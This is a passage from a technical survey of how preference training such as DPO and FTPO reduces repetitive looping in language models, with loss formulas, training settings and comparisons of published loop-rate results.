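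Loop pairs tend to score badly on this measure because the rejected answer is so long. Razin and colleagues found that more than 99% of the inner products between internal states were positive in Llama-3-8B, so a long rejected answer adds many positive terms to the score. If every inner product equaled $c$, the score would be $c\,L_w(L_l - L_w)$, where $L_w$ and $L_l$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. For a chosen answer of 300 tokens and a looping one of 2,300, the score is $600{,}000\,c$. Trimming the looping answer to 340 tokens reduces the score fiftyfold. This is another reason to trim loops, although nobody seems to have tested the score on loop data.

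Pairs that diverge only at the loop have almost the same text, and the evidence on whether such similarity harms DPO is mixed. Earlier work blamed displacement on small edit distances between the two answers, but Razin and colleagues found that edit distance did not predict it in their data. Xie and colleagues trained on pairs of nearly identical mathematics solutions and found that DPO did worse than both modified losses they tried at every setting, which they attribute to the closeness of the pairs. The two results come from different data, and neither involves loops. The chosen reward is the metric to monitor when training on such pairs.

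There is also an argument that on-policy training makes the fall inevitable, which *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarizes. If the answers come from the reference model, the average of $\Delta$ over all of them equals minus a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions, so it can't be positive:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \le 0$$

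This is true of all sampled answers together. The chosen answers are a selected part of that group, and the average for the chosen answers can rise if the rejected answers fall enough. The formula therefore makes a fall likely somewhere, but it does not show that the chosen answers must fall.

### How long training can cause repetition

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found that the missing probability goes to the answer that was already the most probable. They call this the *squeezing effect*, and it follows from the token-level derivative above. When training lowers one token's probability, it raises each other token's logit in proportion to that other token's current probability, so the most probable of them gains most.

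Suppose Wang and colleagues' model has just written the last necessary `endif`. It gives a surplus `endif` a probability of 90%, the correct closing line `@enduml` 9.9%, and `else` 0.1%. (For simplicity, each is one token.) The table shows the result of one large step that pushes down either `else` or `endif`.

| Token | Before | After pushing down `else` | After pushing down `endif` |
|---|---|---|---|
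| `endif` | 90% | 95.3% | 88.1% |
| `@enduml` | 9.9% | 4.7% | 11.8% |
| `else` | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

In this example, pushing down a token that the model would hardly ever have written makes the loop more probable and halves the chance of the correct ending. Pushing down the token that actually starts the loop makes the loop less probable and the correct ending more probable. The example leaves out the chosen answer, which would push `@enduml` up in both cases, but it shows why the rejected answer should contain the model's own mistake. When a rule generates the loop, the first token is the most likely to be one the model would hardly ever write, since the model gives the later copies high probability anyway.

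To test the effect, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs from standard datasets. They tracked the probabilities of many kinds of answer, including the chosen and rejected ones, rephrasings of both, and unrelated sentences. Almost all of these probabilities fell during DPO. The exception was the sequence made by taking the model's top token at each position of the chosen answer. Its average log-probability rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data.

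They suggest that this can make a model repeat itself, because a more sharply peaked distribution makes repeated phrases more likely. The experiment measured probabilities, not loops, so the link to repetition is a hypothesis, though a plausible one given how greedy decoding behaves. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) adds that the squeezed probability tends to go to frequent tokens, which can then trap the model.

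Standard logs don't show the squeezing effect because they cover only the two answers in each pair. Logging the log-probability of the model's top tokens on a fixed set of prompts would reveal it. If that log-probability rises while the rewards for both answers fall, training is concentrating probability on tokens the model already favored.

On-policy rejected answers reduce the problem because they are already probable under the model. For data from other sources, Ren and Sutherland propose running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO. After four passes of DPO, the model trained with this extra step won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude 3. For loops, this would mean first teaching the model to loop, which is hard to recommend when one can sample real loops instead.

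*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, ties the effect to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model can already tell apart from the chosen ones. DPO's weighting is meant to make such pairs contribute almost nothing to the update, but it often leaves a large, noisy gradient on the rejected answer. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the effect to directions in which the loss surface curves steeply. To counter it, the method computes each update at a nearby point where the loss is slightly higher, which favours flatter regions. The paper treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as one phenomenon. Separating them helps with debugging, because the chosen answer can lose probability to a good paraphrase as well as to a loop.

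### Tokens that both answers share

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that DPO could make Meta's open Llama 3 models repeat themselves at the end of an answer ("tail repetition") or stop abruptly. These faults closely resemble the ones a loop repair should fix. The team observed them when the DPO loss included special formatting tokens, such as the header of a turn and the token that ends it. They hypothesized that the faults arise because these tokens appear in both the chosen and the rejected answer, so the loss raises the probability of the same token in one and lowers it in the other. They removed the tokens from the loss for both answers.

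Using this measure when training against loops would remove the signal that teaches the model to stop. In a correctly built loop pair, only the chosen answer has an EOS token, so the conflict doesn't arise, but it does in mixed datasets, where most pairs compare two complete answers. A reasonable but untested compromise is to mask the EOS token in those pairs and leave it unmasked in the chosen answer of loop pairs. The header tokens can be masked in all pairs.

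Aggregate rewards can hide this fault because a single token contributes little to a long answer's log-probability. A better test is to track the probability of EOS at the end of some good answers and at a few points in the middle. A drop in that probability at the end predicts runaway answers, and a rise in the middle predicts answers that stop too early.

### Adding a likelihood term

One repair for displacement is to add an SFT term for the chosen answer to the DPO loss:

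$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

If the chosen answer loses probability, this term grows and pushes that probability back up. The Llama 3 team used a coefficient $\alpha$ of 0.2 and reported that the term preserved the desired formatting and kept the chosen answers from losing probability. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes two other methods from around the same time as DPO, SLiC-HF and RRHF, that also combine a ranking loss with such a term.

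The evidence on repetition is less favourable. *DeLoop* (2026) trains agents that get stuck repeating an action, such as the same tool call, which is a related fault but not a text loop. Adding the term with a coefficient of 1.0 raised the loop rate from 19.0% to 42.1% on one dataset and from 34.7% to 37.3% on another. In a separate experiment, SFT on successful examples after DPO also raised the loop rate, from 6.5% to 29.7%, and another round of DPO lowered it to 2.3%.

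A possible explanation is that the DPO gradient shrinks as the margin grows but the SFT gradient doesn't, so training gradually turns into plain SFT, which has no term that penalizes loops. Coefficients from different papers are hard to compare because the strength of the SFT term also depends on $\beta$ and on whether the software sums or averages over tokens. It seems best to start without the SFT term or with a small coefficient, and to raise the coefficient only if the chosen reward keeps falling.

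Razin and colleagues compared adding the term with filtering the training data. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because both answers in most pairs were refusals. Adding the term prevented the fall, but keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores produced a higher refusal rate. Loop data would have a similar flaw if both answers in a pair looped.

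Two other changes to the loss target displacement more directly. DPOP, a variant from 2024, adds a penalty only while the chosen answer is less probable than under the reference model. MinorDPO, which Xie and colleagues proposed, replaces the rejected answer's change $\Delta(y_l)$ in the loss with

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \Delta(y_l)\bigr)$$

MinorDPO stops pushing a rejected answer down once it is less probable than it was at the start of training. In the MinorDPO paper's mathematics test, it beat the other two methods in most settings and tolerated higher learning rates. Its drawback for loops is that the unwanted answer is already too probable at the start, where $\Delta(y_l)$ is zero. The loss would keep the loop from becoming more probable but would not push it below its starting probability.

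### Dividing by length

Length normalization uses the average change per token instead of the sum. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, combined it with an added likelihood term. They had converted Qwen3.8-27B into a model that reads and writes single bytes, and 46% of its answers then contained repeated 8-grams. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(r_w - r_l - \gamma) - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x), \qquad r = \frac{\beta\,\Delta(y)}{|y|}$$

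with $\beta = 2$, $\alpha = 0.2$ and a required margin $\gamma$ of 0.5. They considered the normalization necessary because the rejected answer was longer in 99% of their pairs. The median lengths were 634 bytes for the chosen answers and 4,918 for the rejected ones.

In the example above, this loss gives a 20-token loop and a 2,000-token loop the same weight. The weight starts at 62% and is still 29% when the probability of each loop token has fallen from 0.999 to 0.5. Under plain DPO, the weight on the longer loop would have dropped close to zero long before that point.

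However, dividing by length also weakens the push on the loop-entry token. Each token in a 2,000-token loop gets a hundredth of the push it would get in a 20-token loop, so trimming is still necessary with normalization.

Zhang and colleagues also show that training can still do damage with a low learning rate and a modified loss. They sampled 61,600 answers from the model and classed 11.9% as bad because they hit the length cap or were too repetitive. Training on 4,460 pairs reduced this to 7.7%, but accuracy on 300 grade-school mathematics problems fell from 97.7% to 80.7%, and the average output grew from 1,198 to 3,681 tokens. This growth is surprising because the shorter answer was preferred in nearly every pair.

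Accuracy recovered to 92.7% when SFT on the model's own shortest correct answers was followed by DPO on 7,004 pairs. The second run also used more pairs and more steps, so the SFT stage may not explain the whole recovery. The 17-point drop in accuracy in the first run is far too large to be chance, and it would not have been visible in either of the rewards in a training log, so every training run should include a small benchmark of ordinary tasks.

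Another run used only 218 pairs and 28 steps. The chosen answer scored higher than the rejected one in 37.5% of pairs, and the model repeated itself more than before. Zhang and colleagues conclude that one shouldn't train at all on so few pairs.

### The learning rate

With DPO, the learning rate can determine whether training removes repetition or causes it. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-7B-Chat for more than 3,000 steps. At learning rates between $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$, the DPO models started to produce repeated tokens or stray symbols. At $10^{-5}$ with a $\beta$ of 0.02 or 0.04, the repetition was so bad that they reported no scores. Even DPOP occasionally repeated tokens at the higher rate with the smallest $\beta$.

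The learning rate and $\beta$ interact because a small $\beta$ keeps the weight high for longer. With a $\beta$ of 0.02, the weight falls to 0.7% only when the two log-probabilities have moved apart by 250, compared with 50 for a $\beta$ of 0.1. Training at a high learning rate therefore keeps taking large steps for much longer. Lowering the rate helps, but Xie and colleagues suspect that enough steps would break the model anyway, as the pushes on the rejected answers accumulate.

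Wang and colleagues used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for three passes over their data and report that this training nearly eliminated loops on their tasks. Zhang and colleagues used a tenth of that rate, and their model still got worse at mathematics. The rates aren't directly comparable because the models, losses and numbers of steps differ. For a first run of ordinary DPO, a rate around $10^{-6}$ or below is safer. If the trained model produces repeated tokens that it never produced before, the learning rate is the first setting to lower.

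### The FTPO loss

FTPO instead trains only the token where the loop starts. Paech and colleagues originally designed it to remove overused phrases. Let $r$ be the rejected token at the trained position and $C$ the set of chosen alternatives. The loss has three terms, all computed on logits.

The preference term raises the chosen tokens above the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_{c \in C} w_c \log\bigl(1 + e^{\mu - (z_c - z_r)}\bigr)}{\sum_{c \in C} w_c}, \qquad w_c = \text{clamp}\left(\frac{\mu - (z_c - z_r)}{\mu},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

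The clamp keeps $w_c$ between 0 and 1. Once a chosen token's logit exceeds the rejected one's by $\mu$ (2 by default), its weight is zero and it no longer contributes. DPO's weight, by contrast, shrinks but never reaches zero.

The target term keeps the chosen and rejected logits from drifting too far from their reference values:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T} \max\bigl(|z_j - z_j^{\text{ref}}| - \tau,\ 0\bigr)^2$$

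$T$ contains the rejected token and all the chosen ones. They can move by up to $\tau$ without penalty.

The remaining term holds the rest of the vocabulary, $N$, in place, with no free range:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{other}} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} (z_j - z_j^{\text{ref}})^2$$

The total loss is the preference term plus the other two, each multiplied by a coefficient. The penalties use logits so that they don't push on unrelated tokens. Probabilities always sum to 1, so if the rejected token loses probability, every other token gains some, and a penalty on probabilities would push on those tokens to undo the change.

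Paech and colleagues tested how much these safeguards matter by training Google's Gemma-3-12B with different settings. They stopped each run once the chosen tokens beat the rejected ones in 95% of cases. The last three columns show the average change in the logits.

| Setting | Writing score | Overused phrases removed | Chosen | Rejected | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 67.8 | 0% | | | |
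| Default | 67.9 | 84.5% | +1.23 | −3.93 | −0.26 |
| $\mu$ raised from 2 to 16 | 19.6 | 98.2% | +1.48 | −7.02 | −0.35 |
| No target term | 39.7 | 94.5% | −2.91 | −8.31 | −3.17 |
| Target term 8 times stronger | 69.7 | 55.9% | +1.18 | −1.50 | +0.07 |

With $\mu$ at 16, the preference term practically never switched off, and the model collapsed into repeating single words, the worst form of the problem the method was meant to fix. Without the target term, all the logits fell. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so the chosen tokens gained almost nothing relative to the rest of the vocabulary, and most of the change came from the fall of the rejected token. The strongest tether protected the quality of the writing but left nearly half of the phrases in place, and that run never reached its accuracy target.

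At the default settings, the chosen tokens gained about 5.2 relative to the rejected token. That is slightly too little to overcome the lead of 6 in the earlier decoding example, but the lead at a loop-entry token is usually much smaller.

### When to stop

Preference accuracy here is the share of examples in which the chosen tokens have higher logits than the rejected token, unlike the accuracy in ordinary DPO logs. It starts low because the rejected token in each example is the one the model picked.

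On this measure, Paech and colleagues could train Gemma-3-12B with FTPO to nearly 100% with little loss in writing quality. With DPO on the same kind of one-token pairs, quality fell sharply after about 40%, and the logits kept moving apart after the chosen token had overtaken the rejected one. Raising $\beta$ to 1.0 reduced the drop in quality to less than 1%, but DPO then removed only 74.7% of the overused phrases, compared with 94.4% for FTPO. These experiments concern phrases in fiction, so the 40% mark shouldn't be taken as a limit for loop repair.

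Much less training was enough to reduce loops. Liquid AI stops when the chosen tokens win in 35% of examples, whereas Paech and colleagues stop at 85% by default. Stopping at 35% typically reduced loop rates from 20–30% to 1–2%. When Liquid AI trained for longer, the model tended to get worse and often developed new loops.

Under random sampling, a model can become much less likely to loop even if the rejected token still wins in most examples, because training can lower that token's probability without making it lose. If training lowers the chance of repeating a passage from 0.9 to 0.5 per pass, the chance of four repeats in a row falls from 66% to 6%. This can't explain the results under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. In that case, the model may have learned more from the examples than the average win rate suggests, but Liquid AI doesn't analyse this.

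Liquid AI trains with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Relatively large ones, with a rank of 128 to 256, worked best. Training lasts at most one pass over the data, with a learning rate between $4 \times 10^{-6}$ and $2 \times 10^{-5}$. This range includes the rates at which Xie and colleagues' DPO models started to repeat tokens, but the FTPO loss and the frozen weights should limit the damage. The right settings still depend on the model. Llama-3.3-70B was so prone to repetition during preference training that Paech and colleagues trained only its output layer, which removed 66% of the phrases.

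The decision to stop training should be based on the loop rate, measured at several checkpoints on prompts that supplied no training pairs. The win rate takes less compute and can show when to start measuring the loop rate. *Jais 3* places its FTPO round before reinforcement learning, but the *DeLoop* result shows that a later stage can bring loops back, so the final measurement should come after the last stage of training.

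A low loop rate can be a sign that the model has cut its reasoning too short. In their third round, Zhang and colleagues reduced the share of bad answers to 0.2%, but 211 of the 252 answers with a chain of thought had one shorter than 60 characters. The median was 28 characters, compared with 136 and 210 in the earlier rounds. The model had mostly stopped repeating itself because it was writing hardly any reasoning. The cause was a rule that picked the shortest correct answer as the chosen one, which favoured answers with little reasoning. Zhang and colleagues then required the chosen answer's reasoning to be at least a quarter as long as the rejected one's, and matched the total lengths of the two answers as closely as possible.

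## How much looping preference training has removed

In most published cases, preference training has cut looping by more than half. The number of looping answers behind these results ranges from fewer than ten to hundreds. Most teams also trained for general quality, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction came from the preference pairs that contained loops.

### Pairs that isolate the loop

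The cleanest test comes from video captioning. *D-ORCA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that writes down who said what and when in a video. After SFT, about 210 of its captions for 964 English test videos (21.8%) were repetitive. To make training pairs, the team sampled two captions from the model for each training video and kept them only if one was complete and the other repetitive. The captions in each pair therefore differ mainly in repetition.

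DPO on these pairs reduced the repetition rate to 0.7%, or about 7 captions. Training took three hours on eight GPUs, with 850 updates of eight pairs each.

Very short captions probably don't explain the drop in looping. Captions that left out dialogue would have raised the word error rate, which counts missing, added and wrong words in the transcribed speech, but it fell from 29.8% to 18.7%. DPO removed the loops but barely changed the share of lines attributed to the right speaker (71.2% before, 71.9% after).

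Tang and colleagues also tried going straight from SFT to reinforcement learning with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several captions for the same video and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Any caption longer than 3,072 tokens scored zero, so this training penalised loops too. After 200 steps, about 41 captions (4.3%) still repeated themselves, six times as many as after DPO. According to the team, the frequent zero scores left GRPO with too little to learn from. Running DPO before GRPO gave a repetition rate of 0.8%.

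The team's main GRPO run had 1,000 steps, so GRPO alone might have removed more loops with longer training. But the main run took 4,800 GPU-hours, compared with 24 for DPO.

Kutalev and Markoff had done something similar for text in 2024, following a method that DeepSeek described earlier that year. Their pairs, drawn from an archive, also set a looping answer against a clean one. They tested two models on requests that tend to provoke repetition, and counted cycles (repetition that fills the model's whole context) separately:

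| Model | Cycles before | Cycles after | Repetitions before | Repetitions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 2.19% | 0.42% | 11.7% | 3.55% |
| 29 billion parameters | 9.41% | 2.42% | 20.43% | 8.71% |

In both models, cycles fell further (by 81% and 74%) than repetitions did (by 70% and 57%). One would expect this if training lowers the chance of each further repeat, because a cycle needs a long run of repeats, while a repetition needs only two copies of a long passage. The larger model was worse before DPO, and even afterwards it produced cycles slightly more often than the smaller model did without DPO.

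Kutalev and Markoff chose training settings that left scores on standard tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge intact. They don't say how many test requests they used or whether any of those requests also supplied training pairs. An overlap would make the improvement look larger than it is.

### Loops mixed in with other preferences

Cardoso and colleagues trained for accurate transcription and against loops at once. They tested five models on 496 pages in Brazilian Portuguese, running each in vLLM with a limit of 8,192 tokens. They report that DPO reduced looping by up to 87.6% compared with SFT alone. In pages, the results look like this:

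| Model | Looping pages, SFT | Looping pages, SFT and DPO | Chance of such a gap if DPO did nothing | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 5 | 2 | 45% | 0.928 → 0.927 |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 8 | 1 | 4% | 0.917 → 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8 | 5 | 58% | 0.904 → 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16 | 7 | 9% | 0.819 → 0.793 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 80 | 20 | under 0.001% | 0.640 → 0.654 |

The quality score averages two measures of similarity to the correct text, and a perfect transcription scores 1. The fourth column gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if DPO had no effect, so that each looping page was a fair coin toss between the model before DPO and the model after it. For Nanonets-OCR2-3B, whose nine looping pages split 8 to 1, that probability is 20 out of 512, or 4%.

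Only the Gemma result is firmly established. The 87.6% reduction is a drop from eight pages to one, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to nearly 100%, compared with 59% to 85% for Gemma. For olmOCR-2-7B, Cardoso and colleagues give a second figure of 0.60% after DPO, or three pages. A gap of five pages to three would arise by chance 73% of the time. The same model also looped on three pages after SFT with LoRA, without DPO.

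A page-by-page comparison could settle one of the doubtful cases, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. All the models transcribed the same pages, so the evidence comes from pages that looped either before or after DPO, but not both. If the seven pages on which Qwen2.5-VL-3B looped after DPO had all looped before it as well, then nine pages were repaired and none broken, which would happen by chance only 0.4% of the time. For olmOCR-2-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, even the most favourable overlap leaves three pages repaired and none broken, which would happen by chance one time in four.

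The four smaller results are more convincing together. Without Gemma, the number of looping pages falls from 37 to 15, and a gap this large would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time. The same difficult pages may appear in several of the counts, so this figure overstates the evidence somewhat. DPO probably reduced looping in this group of models, but the data can't show by how much in each.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B also shows that DPO may only partly repair damage from an earlier stage. Before any tuning, it looped on only 3 pages but transcribed poorly, scoring 0.549. SFT raised the score to 0.819 and the number of looping pages to 16, an increase too large to attribute to chance. DPO reduced the looping pages to 7, still more than the original 3, though that difference could be due to chance. It also lowered the score to 0.793. SFT doesn't always increase looping. Full fine-tuning reduced it in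 Gemma from 34% to 16%, but fine-tuning the same model with LoRA raised it to 52%.

Cardoso and colleagues didn't train any model on the same pairs with the looping answers removed, which limits what the study can show about the effect of loops in training pairs. Most of the pairs concern accuracy, so a general preference for good transcriptions might have produced part of the improvement. They also write that they didn't use the benchmark to select models, but that they chose the DPO settings partly by "benchmark performance". If they mean the same 496 pages, the results after DPO somewhat overstate how well the models perform.

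### What each training stage contributed

Liquid AI mixed loops with other preferences too, but measured looping after every stage of training. The model is LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, and the test used a set of prompts that the company calls representative:

| After this stage | Loop rate | Share of remaining loops removed |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | 15.74% | |
| SFT | 14.98% | 5% |
| DPO | 4.32% | 71% |
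| Reinforcement learning | 0.36% | 92% |

(Mid-training here is the stage before SFT, in which the model first sees worked reasoning.)

Liquid AI doesn't give the number of prompts, but the final looping rate of 0.36% implies at least 274 answers, because one loop in fewer answers would give a higher rate. Even with only 274 answers at each stage, the drops after DPO (from about 41 loops to 12) and after reinforcement learning (from 12 to 1) would be too large to be chance. But it would take about 17,000 answers per stage to tell 15.74% from 14.98% with reasonable confidence, so the small drop during SFT can't be credited to SFT without a much larger test.

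The DPO stage accounts for the fall from 14.98% to 4.32%, but some of its pairs trained only for general quality, so it isn't clear how much of the fall came from rejecting loops. Liquid AI didn't report a run that used only the judge's scores to decide whether to reject loops, which would have shown whether rejecting them automatically made a difference.

The reinforcement learning stage is even harder to interpret. The company penalized repeated n-grams early in this stage, but it also rewarded correct answers, which a model stuck in a loop rarely produces. It also trained separate versions for different skills and merged them repeatedly, so the final model's lineage includes 25 checkpoints. Any of these could have reduced looping. The 92% is also not evidence that reinforcement learning works better than DPO, because reinforcement learning started from a model in which DPO had already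 removed most of the looping. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, where both methods started from the same model, DPO removed more loops.

### Whether fewer loops mean better answers

Liquid AI's later method, Antidoom, trains the model only at the token where a loop starts. On an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B, it reduced looping on hard mathematics and coding prompts from 10.2% to 1.4%. On Qwen3.5-4B, a model from another developer, it reduced the looping rate under greedy decoding from 22.9% to 1%. Liquid AI doesn't say how many answers these percentages are based on.

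Task scores rose for both models, and more for Qwen3.5-4B. Liquid AI attributes the gain for its own model entirely to the reduction in looping, because the model learns nothing new about mathematics or code from the training data. Its measurements at different temperatures support this. Before the training, scores rose with temperature as looping became rarer. Afterwards, both models did best near greedy decoding and worse at a temperature of 1. Liquid AI suggests that the common advice to run reasoning models at a high temperature may exist more because it reduces looping than because it helps models explore more solutions.

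The gain may not come entirely from repaired loops, because the training also makes words such as "Wait" and "So" less likely at some positions, which could change answers that would never have looped. If the whole gain does come from repaired loops, the score can't rise by more than the loop rate falls on the same questions. For Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding, a fall from 22.9% to 1% allows a gain of at most about 22 points. The scores should also be unchanged on the questions where neither version loops.

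Removing a loop doesn't always produce a good answer. After DPO, Gemma looped on 60 fewer of Cardoso and colleagues' 496 pages, but its average quality score rose by only 0.014. That is a total gain of about 7 across all the pages, or 0.12 for each of the 60. Either most of the repaired pages still had poor transcriptions, or DPO made other pages worse. By contrast, jiguack's version of Antidoom raised math accuracy by nearly 14 points.

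The difference may depend on what the model could already do. A reasoning model that keeps rechecking a correct answer only needs to stop, but a small model that loops because it can't read the page still can't produce the correct text once the loop is gone.

### Null results and side effects

Zhang and colleagues report the clearest failures. DPO didn't reduce their byte-level model's repetition on long inputs, either in the run with 218 pairs or in another with 169. SFT on 200 clean examples with long inputs seemed to do better, reducing repetition on a long Chinese task from 20% to zero. In another SFT run, repetition on English inputs fell from 2 answers in 10 to 1 in 10.

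These tests are too small to show that SFT beats DPO. A change from two answers to one could be chance, and if the Chinese test also used ten answers, zero loops would still be compatible with a true rate of 26%. The failed DPO runs are consistent with the other loop repairs, though, because every repair with a known number of pairs used thousands. No published experiment varies the number of pairs alone, so the minimum can only be placed somewhere between a few hundred and a few thousand.

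DPO for other purposes can change repetition in either direction. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *VideoSTF*, tested ten models that describe videos, using 10,000 videos and greedy decoding. They included LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B and a general-purpose DPO version of the same model. The table shows the share of descriptions in which any run of five tokens appeared more than once:

| Frames taken from each video | Original | DPO version |
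|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15% | 11% |
| 24 | 18% | 9% |

With 10,000 videos, differences of this size aren't due to chance. But the definition of repetition is so broad that a description counts if it mentions "the man in the red jacket" twice. The DPO version repeats fewer phrases, which may or may not mean that it gets stuck in loops less often.

*TD-DPO*, by contrast, suggests that ordinary DPO can make looping worse. It links overlong and repetitive output to the lower probability of EOS after training, and to a change in the probability of tokens that the chosen and rejected answers share. The study used 912 training pairs with answers averaging about 13 to 16 characters, so the pairs held no examples of a long answer ending properly. Anyone who uses DPO for tone, safety or accuracy should therefore measure looping before and after, even if the model did not loop to begin with.

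### How the results compare

The next table shows the share of faults that training removed, by the source of the rejected answers. The detectors, models and prompts differ between rows, so only large differences mean much.

| Training | Rejected answers | Faults removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | the model's own loops | 97% |
| Liquid AI, Antidoom | the model's own loop-entry tokens | 86% and 96% |
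| Liquid AI, DPO stage | the model's own loops and weak answers | 71% |
| Kutalev and Markoff | archived loops, filtered by perplexity | 57% to 81% |
| Cardoso and colleagues | loops and poor transcriptions from four models | 38% to 88% |
| Zhang and colleagues, first run | the model's own repetitive or cut-off answers | 35% |

The largest reductions come from training on the model's own loops and little else, which fits the case for on-policy data. On-policy loops are a sensible default, but they don't guarantee a large reduction. Zhang and colleagues (last row) used on-policy pairs chosen for repetition, and their first run removed only about a third of the bad answers. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all loops on three narrow tasks using rejected answers written by rule instead of the model's own loops.

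Some looping remained in every case in the table. The people who ran the training also chose the test and the detector each time. Only Tang and colleagues, who tried reinforcement learning from the same starting point, report a comparison with another way of training the same model against loops.

### Answers that run on without a loop

Nearly all of these results concern repetition. Most of the studies wouldn't count a response that keeps producing new text until it reaches the length limit, though it can use just as much compute as one that loops.

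Unusually, Zhang and colleagues examined the two faults separately. They gave an earlier byte-level model 198 difficult science questions under greedy decoding, with a limit of 16,384 bytes. Of the answers, 34 (17%) filled the limit without reaching a conclusion. About half of these were loops, such as a formatting command or line break repeated endlessly. The other half contained almost no repeated text, but the model kept revising its reasoning, with phrases such as "Let me reconsider" and "Actually".

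A repetition detector would therefore have missed about half of the runaway answers. Zhang and colleagues trace the second kind to the training data, which contained no examples of how to end a very long chain of thought. Training against loops doesn't supply such examples, so there is little reason to expect it to fix this fault.

The detectors of Cardoso and colleagues, Liquid AI, and Kutalev and Markoff all require repeated text, so they miss this kind of failure. Zhang and colleagues count answers that hit the limit, but combine them with repetition in a single rate. Their training pairs also focus on loops, since the rejected answer is the most repetitive of the bad answers.

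A repair could therefore make non-looping runaways more common without anyone noticing. This may have happened in Zhang and colleagues' first DPO run, where the rate of bad answers fell by a third while average output length tripled.

Speech generation makes the problem easier to see, because some speech models predict the end of an answer separately from its content. *GEPARD* (Pavlov, Abdurazakov and Bakashov, 2026) describes a model that produces about 21 audio frames per second and has a separate output for the stop signal. Only about one training frame in 150 is a stop. If the loss treats all frames equally, the model learns to predict "continue" every time and never stops, so Pavlov and colleagues give each stop frame 25 times the weight. Even so, inputs of one or two words can make a speech model run on or skip words, so they repeat the short text in the model's input.

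General measures of speech quality don't isolate looping either. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) compares a speech model before and after DPO. On one test, the word error rate fell in eight of nine languages, including from 4.08% to 0.83% in German, but rose from 3.39% to 4.99% in Hindi. The model also skipped fewer words. An error rate counts repeated and misread words alike, so these figures can't show whether DPO changed how often the model loops or fails to stop.

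A team that already flags loops and length-limit hits separately can distinguish the two faults with little extra work by reporting both figures before and after training. The median length of the remaining answers would also show whether the model has become much more verbose or has started to stop too early.

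## Whether the gains hold outside the training distribution

Most published tests of loop repairs use prompts that resemble the training data. The *training distribution* is the range of prompts, tasks, languages and answer lengths from which a team draws its pairs. Real users soon go beyond it, and operators may also change the temperature, compress the model or train it again. The evidence differs a lot between these changes:

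| Change | Tests after preference training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts, same task | several studies | large reductions in loops |
| New task | none | unknown |
| New language | translation errors, mostly repetitive | 81% to 97% fewer errors |
| Longer answers | none that vary length alone | unknown |
| Other temperatures | two models | higher task scores |
| Degraded inputs | none | unknown |
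| Quantization | two models | from no change to 55 times as many loops |
| Later training | two studies | one rise and one fall |

### New prompts, new tasks and longer answers

The smallest change from the training data is a new example of a trained task. Cardoso and colleagues tested on 496 pages that they had kept out of training. They took 413 from existing datasets of Brazilian Portuguese text and added 83 legal and administrative documents. Like the test pages, the training pages were mostly in Brazilian Portuguese and included handwriting, so only the source of the pages changed. The *D-ORCA* video captions and jiguack's 153 mathematics problems were also new examples of trained tasks.

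Neither Kutalev and Markoff nor Wang and colleagues say whether they kept their test prompts out of training, so either study may have tested on prompts used in training.

None of these studies tests whether a repair for one task carries over to another. Wang and colleagues report the training cost for each task, which suggests a separate run for each, so they could easily have tested the model trained on method lists on the diagram task. They do warn that the model may need retraining as new failures emerge.

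A repair may not fully transfer. Duan and colleagues found that larger reasoning models had fewer statement loops but no fewer numerical ones, so the two kinds probably have different causes, and training on one may do little for the other. Milder repetition can also remain after training. Cardoso and colleagues' finished models still tend to copy parts of a page's header, footer or margin into the main text. Their loop detector misses this because the answer ends normally, but a separate script that looks for exact copies fixed more than 80% of cases.

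Longer answers give a model more opportunities to loop. Suppose that a repaired model loops in 1% of its 2,000-token answers and that the chance of entering a loop is the same at every token. A 32,000-token answer is 16 times as long, so its loop rate is

$$1 - 0.99^{16} \approx 15\%$$

The chance per token probably isn't constant in practice, but a good result on short answers clearly says little about long ones.

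The evidence on temperature is more encouraging. Liquid AI tested both of its repaired models at several temperatures, and scores rose most at the low ones.

### New languages

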